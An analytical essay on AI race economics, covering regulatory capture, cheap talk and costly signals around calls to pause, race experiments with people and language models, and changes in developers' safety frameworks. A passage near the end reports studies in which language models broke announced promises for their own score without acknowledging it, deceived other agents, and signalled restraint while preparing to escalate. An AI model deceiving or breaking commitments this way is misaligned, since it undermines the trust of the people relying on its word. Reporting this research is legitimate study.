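A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule also raises its competitors' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive competitors out. Predatory pricing loses money from the first day and pays off only if the competitors leave. Competitors with higher costs cut their output quickly, so the company can raise its price or take customers at once, even if those competitors stay in the market. The paper includes product standards and other regulations among the ways to raise rivals' costs, and notes that a mandatory standard might exclude rivals while costing its sponsor almost nothing.

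Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Suppose a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by ΔMC. It also raises the dominant firm's average cost by ΔAC. The fringe produces less and the price goes up. Even if the dominant firm doesn't change its own output, it profits if

ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)η)) > ΔAC,

where σ is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and η measures how strongly the fringe expands when the price rises. The left side is the increase in price.

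Suppose the dominant developer has half the market, ε is 1, and η is 2. The price then rises by half of the small developers' extra cost. If a rule costs them an extra $2 per million tokens, the price rises by $1, and the dominant developer profits if its own costs rise by less than $1. If customers are quicker to stop buying, with ε at 3, the price rises by only 50 cents.

In this model the dominant company gains, so a front-runner has its own reason to like regulation. If it already employs a large testing department, a law that requires one costs it little. Salop and Scheffman cite an older case in which an industry-wide contract raised wages at all firms but did more harm to small ones, which relied on labour, than to large ones, which relied on machines.

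A trailing developer can use the same method if it can find a rule that hurts the front-runner more than itself. Salop and Scheffman (1987) found that a company doesn't necessarily need market power in the usual sense to raise its rivals' costs. A rule with a threshold just above the trailing developer's own models would leave its costs unchanged, so it would benefit from any customers it picked up. But it would still have to get the rule passed, and every other company below the threshold would share the benefit of its lobbying.

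Having something to gain therefore doesn't distinguish trailing companies from leading ones. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics of the 2026 calls for pacing who suspected that government intervention would mainly protect the incumbents. The details of a proposal are better evidence of motive. A front-runner would prefer high fixed costs or a freeze, while a trailing developer would prefer a threshold high enough to exempt it.

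The inequality has no term for danger, so a company that passes the test would support the rule whether its product is harmless or could kill people. A company's support is evidence about the danger only if the company expects to lose money from the rule. Agreeing to be regulated doesn't show that it expects a loss. Salop and Scheffman point out that a rule that raises everyone's costs equally can still raise the whole industry's profits, if customers have few alternatives and marginal costs rise by more than average costs.

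The theory was contested early on. By late 1989 the head of America's Federal Trade Commission was publicly worrying about such tactics, while an article in the Cato Institute's regulation review was criticising the models behind them. A rule that benefits one company also isn't necessarily bad for everyone else. Higher costs generally mean higher prices, but a rule that prevented a disaster could leave customers better off while enriching the company that sponsored it.

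### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry or some of its firms shape the rules for their own benefit. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described how this can happen without anybody lying. His example was the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did so because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

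Yandle reached this view after the American government hired him in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He found that many of the regulators he had expected to teach already knew plenty of economics, and that some companies feared he would get rid of costly rules they had to obey. He concluded that industries want protection from competition and new technology, while regulators want to avoid problems such as making mistakes, enforcing complicated rules and annoying legislators. A simple, uniform rule suits regulators. London's weavers obtained one in the thirteenth century, when Magna Carta required all cloth to have the same dimensions as theirs.

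Officials might also adopt a single capability threshold, or a fixed date on which all training stops, because it is easy to check, with little thought about which developer it favours.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It explains how a rule wins support, not whether the rule is good. Alcohol did the same harm whether or not bootleggers profited from laws restricting its sale. Yandle also thought that the most successful schemes of this kind needed a widespread public concern. If so, profiteers will be drawn to real problems, and the fact that someone profits from a warning is a poor reason to dismiss it.

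The Baptists' support for the law was evidence that they thought alcohol harmful, since they would not have asked for it otherwise, whereas the bootleggers would have asked for it whatever they believed. At an AI company, both motives may be present in the same meeting or the same person, but changing the proposal can help to distinguish them. Bootleggers would have stopped supporting a Sunday law that also paid for raids on illegal sellers. Likewise, if a developer backs a pause that covers only models slightly more capable than its own and opposes one that includes its own, its support depended on the exemption. If it backs both, the competitive gain from the exemption cannot be the whole explanation.

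### When cheap talk carries information

Most calls for a pause are cheap talk, since the caller gives up nothing by making one and nobody can check or enforce it. They can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what a well-informed speaker can convey to a decision-maker who knows that their interests differ. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture goes through the standard example, which is easy to adapt to a pause.

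Suppose the danger from AI justifies a pause of between 0 and 12 months, and the government initially considers every length in that range equally likely. A trailing developer knows the right length but always wants one month more, because a longer pause helps it catch up. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual pause and the one it wants, so large errors matter much more than small ones.

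The developer can't credibly state the exact length, because if the government believed it, the developer would add a month every time. If the government subtracted a month to compensate, the developer would add two.

A vaguer message can still be honest. Suppose the developer can say only that the danger is "low", meaning that it justifies less than 4 months, or "high". The government orders 2 months if it hears "low", since 2 is the middle of the range from 0 to 4, and 8 months if it hears "high". If the right length is 3 months, the developer would like 4, which is closer to 2 than to 8, so it truthfully says "low". If the right length is 6 months, it would like 7 and truthfully says "high". The line has to be at 4 months because the developer would then like 5, which is halfway between the two orders, so it doesn't mind which it gets.

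A larger bias moves the line down. If the developer wants two extra months, the line falls to 2 months, and "high" covers most of the range. If it wants three, the line reaches zero, so the government learns nothing and orders 6 months whatever the developer says. A smaller bias allows finer distinctions. If the developer wants only half a month extra, it can honestly sort the danger into three categories, which cover 2, 4 and 6 months of the range.

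A biased speaker can be informative if it wants more restraint when the danger is greater and its bias is small enough. A trailing developer that wants the longest possible pause at any level of danger fails the first condition, so its call for a pause provides no information about the danger.

The audience must also know roughly how biased the speaker is. This is difficult with AI because outsiders can't see a company's unreleased models, which makes it hard to tell how far behind the company is. Honest communication can fail even when the bias is small. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) describes a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker, knowing this, has no reason to choose its words with care. Officials could create this situation by deciding in advance that all safety claims are marketing.

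The credibility of a safety claim also depends on what the developer asks for. A company gains from its rival's restraint at any level of danger, so a demand that only the rival slow down provides almost no information about the danger. A rule that binds both reduces both companies' profits, so a developer that expected to be bound equally would have reason to ask for it only if it thought the danger was large enough to justify the loss.

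### Costly signals

A company whose statements aren't believed can try to prove its sincerity by giving something up. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how this works using the example of an employer who can't tell good workers from bad ones. A good worker produces 2 and a bad worker produces 1. Reaching education level y costs a bad worker y and a good worker y/2, and education doesn't make either more productive.

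Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level of education and 1 to everyone else. If the level is above 1, bad workers won't study for it, because reaching it would cost them more than the extra pay of 1. Good workers will still study as long as the level is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

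A unilateral pause can serve as the signal in place of education. Suppose a developer gains 1 if officials believe it is sincere. An insincere developer loses 1 for each month it pauses alone, while a sincere one loses only 0.5 because it values avoiding the danger. A three-week pause would not show sincerity, since an insincere developer would also gain from it. A six-week pause would, because only a sincere developer would gain from it. If the pause lasted more than two months, even a sincere developer would lose more than it gained.

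Pausing is a poor way for a trailing developer to show that its safety concerns are sincere. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the front-runner's capability creates danger, so a sincere trailing developer avoids no danger by pausing. It loses as much as an insincere one would, and no length of pause can distinguish the two. That assumption is too strong, since weaker systems can also do harm, but the problem is still real, and it is worse if the company's next AI system wasn't ready anyway. A front-runner that pauses gives up something everyone can see.

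A sincere trailing developer can send a better signal by committing in advance to limits that would bind it once it caught up, or by letting outside evaluators inspect its unreleased models. Inspection is a much smaller burden for a company that intends to keep to a limit than for one that plans to race as soon as the front-runner has stopped.

Costly signals are also wasteful. Sobel notes that in the usual version of these models, all but the lowest type of sender put more into the signal than they would if the receiver could see the truth. A careful developer might give up months of progress to convince people of something an inspector could have confirmed in a week.

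Reputation can also give people some reason to believe a claim. Spence wrote about job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. He noted that more prominent people who expect to be heard again have a reason to report accurately now, so that others will believe them later. This incentive may be weak for the heads of AI companies, even though they speak often, because a forecast of catastrophe may take years to test, and a chief executive who needs to raise money this quarter might not care much about being believed that far ahead.

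### Silence, candour and evidence that others can check

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from an older approach in which the speaker can withhold information but can't lie. Test results are closer to the second case if outsiders can repeat the test.

Suppose three developers have models that help an attacker succeed in 10%, 20% and 60% of attempts. Customers know that all three have tested for this but haven't seen the results, so they assume 30% for each. The developer with 10% publishes its result to avoid being judged by that average. Customers now assume 40% for the other two, so the one with 20% publishes as well. Only the developer with 60% hasn't published, and customers can infer that its result is the worst.

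Competition stops rewarding candour about test results if customers can't tell whether a developer ran the test, because a developer that stays silent may have no result to report. A company with a bad result can then pass as one that never ran the test, and a company that suspects it would get a bad result has a reason not to run it. If testing were mandatory, companies could no longer explain their silence by saying they hadn't tested.

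Developers in a race also have reason to stay silent when the evidence would show rivals what a model can do, or when the fault is in their own product alone. A developer that admits such a fault loses customers to competitors who have admitted nothing. Developers gain more from candour when every company's product shares the danger, when the news will come out anyway, or when disclosure might lead to a rule that binds rivals. A statement such as "our current model helped a tester to plan an attack" therefore deserves more weight than a chief executive's warning that AI in general may end in disaster, because the company risks more by making it.

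In a patent race, a trailing firm can publish its partial results to try to slow the front-runner. Patent offices protect only inventions that are new and not obvious given what is already public, and the published results make the front-runner's next step look more obvious. The front-runner may then have to go further before it can get a patent, which gives the trailing firm more time. The trailing firm's motive is plainly hostile, but its results are as useful to readers as if it had published them out of generosity, because readers can check them.

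A leading developer can also share knowledge with a trailing one. In *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge*, d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet studied two participants in a research race who bargain over what the leader has learnt so far, with a licence fee that depends on how much the leader discloses. In their sequential bargaining games, the trailing participant could obtain full disclosure even though it didn't know beforehand what the leader had learnt. A leading AI developer might have an even simpler reason to share safety findings, and to share them for free, if a rival's accident would hurt it too.

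A trailing developer that wants a pause can publish its evidence, as the losing firm does in a patent race. If it believes the front-runner's models are dangerous, it can release a demonstration that anyone can repeat. Its bias then matters mainly for what it leaves out. A company could run twenty tests and accurately report only the two with alarming results, so readers should ask how many tests it ran.

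### How far a warning should move a listener

Even without verifiable evidence, a listener can estimate how credible a call for a slowdown is. The following numbers are illustrative assumptions.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is high. A trailing developer would like a slowdown in either case, so it would call for one with 90% probability if the danger were high and 70% if it were low. Out of 1,000 such situations, the danger is high in 300, and the developer calls for a slowdown in 270 of them. The danger is low in the other 700, and it calls for one in 490 of those. The danger is therefore high in 270 of the 760 cases where the developer calls for a slowdown, so hearing the call raises the listener's estimate from 30% to 36%.

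Now suppose the call to slow down comes from a front-runner that would lose by slowing down. It makes the call with probability 0.5 if the danger is high and 0.05 if it is low. In 1,000 cases, 300 of them with high danger, that gives 150 calls when the danger is high and 35 when it is low. Hearing the call therefore raises the listener's estimate that the danger is high from 30% to 81%.

| What the listener observes | Chance that the danger is high |
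|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| The trailing developer calls for a slowdown | 36% |
| The trailing developer stays silent | 12.5% |
| The front-runner calls for a slowdown | 81% |
| The front-runner stays silent | 18% |
| The trailing developer calls and the front-runner stays silent | 22% |

A warning from a developer that stands to gain from it is still weak evidence for the danger. A listener who lowers the estimate below 30% because of the trailing developer's motive is making a mistake, since a call would count against the danger only if the company were more likely to make it when the danger was low. The mistake is easy to make in the last row, where the trailing developer makes the call and the estimate falls to 22%. The front-runner's silence causes that fall. The silence alone would have lowered the estimate to 18%, and the call raised it slightly. This assumes that the two companies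 decide independently, given the level of danger.

A listener learns more when a trailing developer doesn't call for a slowdown than when it does, because such a company would nearly always ask for one and gives up an advantage by not asking.

These results depend on what each company stands to gain, which its rank indicates only roughly. If the front-runner expected the rule to lock in its lead, it might call for a slowdown with probability 0.8 when the danger was high and 0.5 when it was low. Its call would then raise the estimate only to 41%. A call can be weak evidence even when it is sincere. A chief executive who believed that every new model was a threat would also call for a slowdown in most situations where the danger was low, and a listener would learn just as little from it.

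A trailing developer can make its call more informative by asking for something that would hurt it. Suppose it asks for a limit that would also stop its own training, and that it would make this request with probability 0.6 if the danger were high and 0.2 if it were low. The same listener, starting from a 30% belief that the danger is high, should now move to 56%.

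## Experiments in which people and language models race

Researchers can test some predictions about races by paying people to take part in simplified ones. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, July 2026), players chose between speed and safety but couldn't talk to each other. The game can therefore help show whether being behind makes people careless, but not whether it makes them warn others of danger.

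### A race for a two-pound prize

The researchers recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average and players didn't know when it would end. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

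Players also earned a few points per round, and Unsafe always earned 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the opponent did. But at the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With the maximum at 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Tied players faced the same kind of risk, but a loser faced none, and one player's setback never harmed the other.

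Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected choices in a separate gambling task to predict how people would play. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

Some Unsafe play makes sense even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the prize at a 10% risk of a setback. That player earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe. But a winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time ran a risk of about 50% under the higher maximum and 34% under the lower one. People played as if the two were the same.

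The researchers added the 10% version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Participants in that version chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One figure caption in the paper reverses this difference.) The three versions ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans, for example, made up 69% of the lowest-risk group and 23% of the middle-risk group. The difference is no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

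### Whether falling behind makes people careless

The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after their planned tests had failed. It covers 2,888 choices that 338 people made from the second round onwards.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. In the fullest version of the analysis, when the player's own last move was Safe and the race was level, the player's log-odds of choosing Unsafe were 0.607 higher if the opponent had just played Unsafe. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. Even this result depends on the method. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and just misses statistical significance.

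Race position had a weaker effect, and its direction depended on what the player had just done. If both players had last chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296. If the player's own last move was Unsafe, an interaction term added 0.466 per step, so a lead raised the log-odds instead. The table applies the paper's combined coefficients for each case to a player who would have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe if the race were level.

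| Player's last move | Opponent's last move | Change in log-odds per step ahead | Chance of Unsafe when one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

So falling behind was associated with more Unsafe play mainly among people who had just played Safe. The coefficient of −0.296 is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it shrinks to −0.238 and is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out players' first moves. On average, trailing players were no more reckless than leading ones. Without the interaction terms, the coefficient for being ahead is slightly positive, at 0.106 or 0.065 depending on whether first moves are included, and neither is significant at the 5% level.

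Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Are More Diverse* that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This follows from the rules and isn't evidence against the paper's title. Every player advances one step per round plus half a step for each Unsafe move, so whoever chooses Unsafe more often wins.

The title has a more serious problem because, under the same arithmetic, a player could fall behind only by being more careful than the opponent. A player who then switched to Unsafe may have feared losing or resented being the only careful one. Real developers also fall behind because they have fewer chips or made a bad research bet, and we can't tell from the game how they would react.

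The rules also gave trailing players a good reason to choose Unsafe, because a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points each round at no risk. In a nine-round race with the 60% maximum, a player who was comfortably ahead would add almost 7 percentage points to the chance of losing more than 100 points by choosing Unsafe. Given this difference in incentives, the weak effect of position is surprising.

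The word "drives" in the title is therefore too strong, because it implies a cause, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their coefficients are associations. Their data provide better evidence that people respond to a rival's carelessness by being careless themselves.

Experiments on patent races suggest that being behind can also make people give up. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* assigned some players a lead at the start, so that starting positions did not reflect past caution. Players invested most when they were level, less when they led and least when they trailed. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) found that stronger competition made level firms invest more and trailing firms invest less, particularly when little time remained.

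These results are compatible with those of the AI race game because the two games had different incentives. Players in a patent race pay for speed, so someone who expects to lose can save money by slowing down. In the AI race game, the faster option also earned more immediately. A trailing AI company faces both incentives, so it might decide that another data centre isn't worth buying and still cut its testing, which saves money and time.

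### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, reported an experiment in which language models played the same game. They used seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, several of them small, cheap versions such as GPT-5-nano. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared 60 records of play from each model with those of 340 people.

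They also trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from five facts, including the opponent's last move and the gap between the players. The last two columns of the table show how much the predictions depended on each of those two facts.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of opponent's last move | Weight of race position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
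| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose Unsafe at a rate between those of the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices were only weakly related to its opponent's last move. The 43% figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. That model nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. Its opponent was a copy that did the same, so the opponent's last move only indicated which version of the game they were playing.

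People varied much more than any one model. The researchers grouped the first five rounds of every record into eleven common patterns, and all eleven occurred among the people. Every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into two of these patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three.

With three to five players, GPT-5-nano at first chose Unsafe 20% of the time in the lead and 33% in last place, consistent with the title of the human study. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, the model chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal comes from the scoring, because a copy of the model that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time regardless of its position.

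The description of the executive affected the models' play far more than position in the race did. Changing the description from the most cautious of six levels to the most daring raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk tolerance had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but the study doesn't establish this.

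These results are very weak evidence about how companies behave. The models had no investors, staff or reputation, and their caution depended largely on a sentence that the researchers wrote. A simulation of Google or Anthropic built this way would mostly reproduce its designer's assumptions about how cautious each company is.

### Promises and warnings

Neither race experiment let the players communicate, so evidence about safety claims has to come from other games. People in laboratories often act on cheap talk. In *The Persistent Power of Promises*, Ederer and Schneider (2018) found that communication raised cooperation, trust and trustworthiness by about 50%, even when three weeks passed between the messages and the choices.

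The effect is less dependable in larger groups. In *The Effects of Non-Binding Promises on Sequential Cooperation*, Casal, Mittone and Ploner (2026) ran a game in which five players gained only if they kept cooperating one after another. Cooperation rose when every player had to make a free promise, but it did not improve significantly when promises were optional or cost money. If this carries over to AI, a pledge that every developer has to sign might achieve more than one that only a few volunteer to sign, though companies have far more to gain from breaking a pledge than these players did.

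*Communication in Context* provides the closest evidence on whether audiences discount claims by interested speakers. A sender decided how to divide $10 with a receiver, but first made a non-binding offer. The receiver could accept the sender's eventual decision or take an outside option. In some versions, senders competed for the receiver's participation. Competition led senders to offer more, but they handed over no more than they did without it, and receivers were no more willing to take part. Receivers evidently discounted the inflated offers, which the paper sums up as "6 is the new 5".

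The receivers still took an offer of $6 as a sign that the sender would share fairly, much as they would have taken an offer of $5 without competition. An audience could interpret AI companies' safety claims the same way, by assuming that every company exaggerates and adjusting for it. That is much harder than in the experiment, where receivers knew that the sum was $10 and could see whether senders were competing.

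People may also trust a statement too much because it took effort to make. In *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024), senders made promises that took different amounts of effort. Recipients trusted more often when the promise had taken more effort, but the senders of those promises weren't significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients didn't say they believed the laborious promises more. A developer that publishes a long and expensive safety report might similarly gain trust, even if the report doesn't distinguish it from a careless rival.

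Experiments on warnings have mostly varied who gives the warning, not what they gain from it. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 people false information with a warning label from a social media platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI. All four labels reduced trust in the information, and the AI's was modestly more effective. The difference was mainly among people who distrusted news organisations, which suggests that how much the source matters depends on the audience's existing attitudes. None of the four sources had a competitor that its warning could hold back.

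At least one experiment has shown people an AI warning from a speaker with a stake in the matter. *Paper Summary*, which describes research on communicating the risk of human extinction to Americans and Dutch people, lists a 2023 video of Elon Musk's "last warning" among the items participants saw. The researchers compared participants' estimates of the risk before and after they saw an item. To measure whether people discounted the warning because of Musk's business interests, the researchers would have had to show it to another group along with a reminder of those interests.

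Language models can also make promises and threats, but the evidence here is less direct. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models what they and the other players had supposedly announced, then let them choose in private. In one game, players could contribute up to five tokens to a shared fund, which grew and paid out equally to everyone. Averaged over six such games, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of cases. Most of these departures served the model's own score, and the models' written reasoning usually didn't acknowledge a broken promise. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models broke promises they had never chosen to make. Shi and colleagues expect models to break their own promises too, but left testing this for later work.

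Two other simulations let models choose their own messages. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), models managed industrial, military and natural resources and could declare future attacks. These declarations reduced the risk of extinction without reducing conflict, and some models deceived others even without permission to lie. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put models in charge of rival nuclear powers, one ahead in technology and the other in conventional forces. Each model's signals were separate from its actions, so it could signal restraint while preparing to escalate. That separation would be useful in an experiment on AI companies, but the messages here were about the speaker's own intentions, not a danger to both sides.

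### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who are behind in a race use safety warnings to slow the front-runner. Even theoretical work on what rivals say before a contest has looked at other messages. For instance, *Communication and commitment in contests* (Fu, Gürtler and Münster, 2013) analyses how a favourite can discourage an underdog by declaring its confidence in winning.

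Researchers could adapt the AI race game to fill the gap. They would give a randomly chosen player a two-step head start, so that being behind no longer reflected past caution, and a setback would wipe out both players' earnings. The danger would be high in some races and low in others. One player, sometimes the one ahead and sometimes the one behind, would see evidence of the danger level and send a message to a third participant acting as regulator. The regulator could order a three-round pause, and would earn points for progress and lose them after a setback.

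The pause would bind only the front-runner in some races and both players in others. If trailing players exaggerated the danger more when only the front-runner had to stop, their warnings would be strategic. The researchers would tell only half of the regulators which player had sent the warning, to see whether knowing this made them discount warnings from trailing players. Because regulators might discount these warnings too much, the researchers could then compare the discount with how often the warnings had been false.

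The experiment should also ask senders privately how dangerous they think the race is and pay them for accuracy. A trailing player who told the regulator the danger was high but privately estimated it as low would be lying. If trailing players gave higher private estimates than leading players who had seen the same evidence, their position in the race would have changed their beliefs, and their warnings could be both sincere and biased.

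Such a study would need to be fairly large. Suppose trailing players gave false warnings in 70% of low-danger races and leading players in 50%. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% probability would take about 90 low-danger races for each kind of sender. With as many high-danger races, testing one version of the pause would take 360 races and 1,080 people, about three times as many as played the original game. Measuring the effect of reputation would require the same senders and regulators to meet repeatedly and learn afterwards which warnings had been true.

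## How developers changed their safety practices as competition grew

People in the laboratory race tended to become careless after their opponents had been careless. Several frontier developers have written a similar response into their safety frameworks, which are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), a research organisation in London. A framework is only a promise, but companies publish each new version, so outsiders can see which requirements a developer has dropped and when.

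### Clauses that depend on rivals

A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what already exists. If an attacker can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second company might argue that its own equally capable model adds little marginal risk, even without protections. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks compared their risks with those of competitors' models, openly or by implication.

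In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* introduced a clause that lets the company change its safeguards in response to rivals. The framework classes a model as High capability if it makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and as Critical if it opens a new route. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one. But if a rival develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires.

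A clause in OpenAI's safety policy allows it to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases an unprotected model. OpenAI must first confirm the facts about the rival and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Its stated reason is that the rival's model would limit how much danger OpenAI's own safeguards could prevent. OpenAI publicly presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

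Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke this clause. Its internal Safety Advisory Group considers the danger already posed by other companies' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the clause's conditions don't apply to that judgement.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and of another change, which made OpenAI's testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said it made the second change because AI persuasion needs society-wide solutions and doesn't meet the company's definition of severe harm.

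Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, didn't mention rivals' models in its first safety framework in 2024. In February 2025, it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still takes rivals into account. For models that people could misuse, Google considers the risk added by its own release likely to be low if publicly available models are similarly capable and "have few mitigations". For models that could automate AI research, the release test doesn't consider rivals' protections against misuse, though Google may still compare its security against theft with that of its rivals.

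Google's stated reason is that some protections benefit society much less unless every relevant company adopts them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, found the new version better overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This matters for the clause because Google alone decides whether a rival has few protections.

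Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Meta gave no detailed reason for this definition, as Williams and colleagues point out. It favours a developer that is behind. If a front-runner has already released a model that attackers can use, an equally capable model that Meta releases months later isn't essential to the attack, so Meta can treat it as below the threshold. Meta issued version 1.1 in July 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

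xAI's rules for accepting risk don't mention competitors. In August 2025 xAI (2025) set numerical limits instead. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. In June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced those limits with a requirement that the risks be "acceptable", with a margin of safety but no figure. It followed the European Union's code of practice for its list of risks and said that it might change its approach as it gained experience. A developer whose limits are this loose has little need for an exception to them.

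### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments.

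In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that it was reinforcing the parts of the policy that had worked and making its decisions more transparent. It dropped the pledge because it saw a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that he didn't think it "made sense for us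 to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now promises a delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary.

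Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, the situation in which the formal models predict the most danger. Anthropic might also seldom be able to show a significant lead, since the leading developer changes so often. The second promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promises further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) limits the term to models that either could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or are part of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. A model that could help make a biological weapon might fall well short of that, though Anthropic says it will keep its existing protections against such misuse whatever its rivals do.

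Anthropic gave up the pledge because it feared a situation that, it wrote, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, and called this a clarification. The addition doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had essentially given up hard commitments in favour of arguments it finds reasonable. He thought it better to drop a commitment openly than to break it silently later. The change was less abrupt than it looked, because the 2024 exception already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards, though only if a particular rival passed a particular threshold. Anthropic no longer has to identify a rival.

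Gan's model partly supports Anthropic's reasoning, since a developer that slowed down alone reduced the risk only modestly. The model doesn't include Anthropic's other concern, that a careful developer must stay near the front to do useful safety research.

Developers will often be unsure how capable or careful their rivals are, and the frameworks lead to different results when they are.

| Framework | What follows if the developer is unsure about its rivals |
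|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It can't use the clause, so its normal safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It has no duty to delay |
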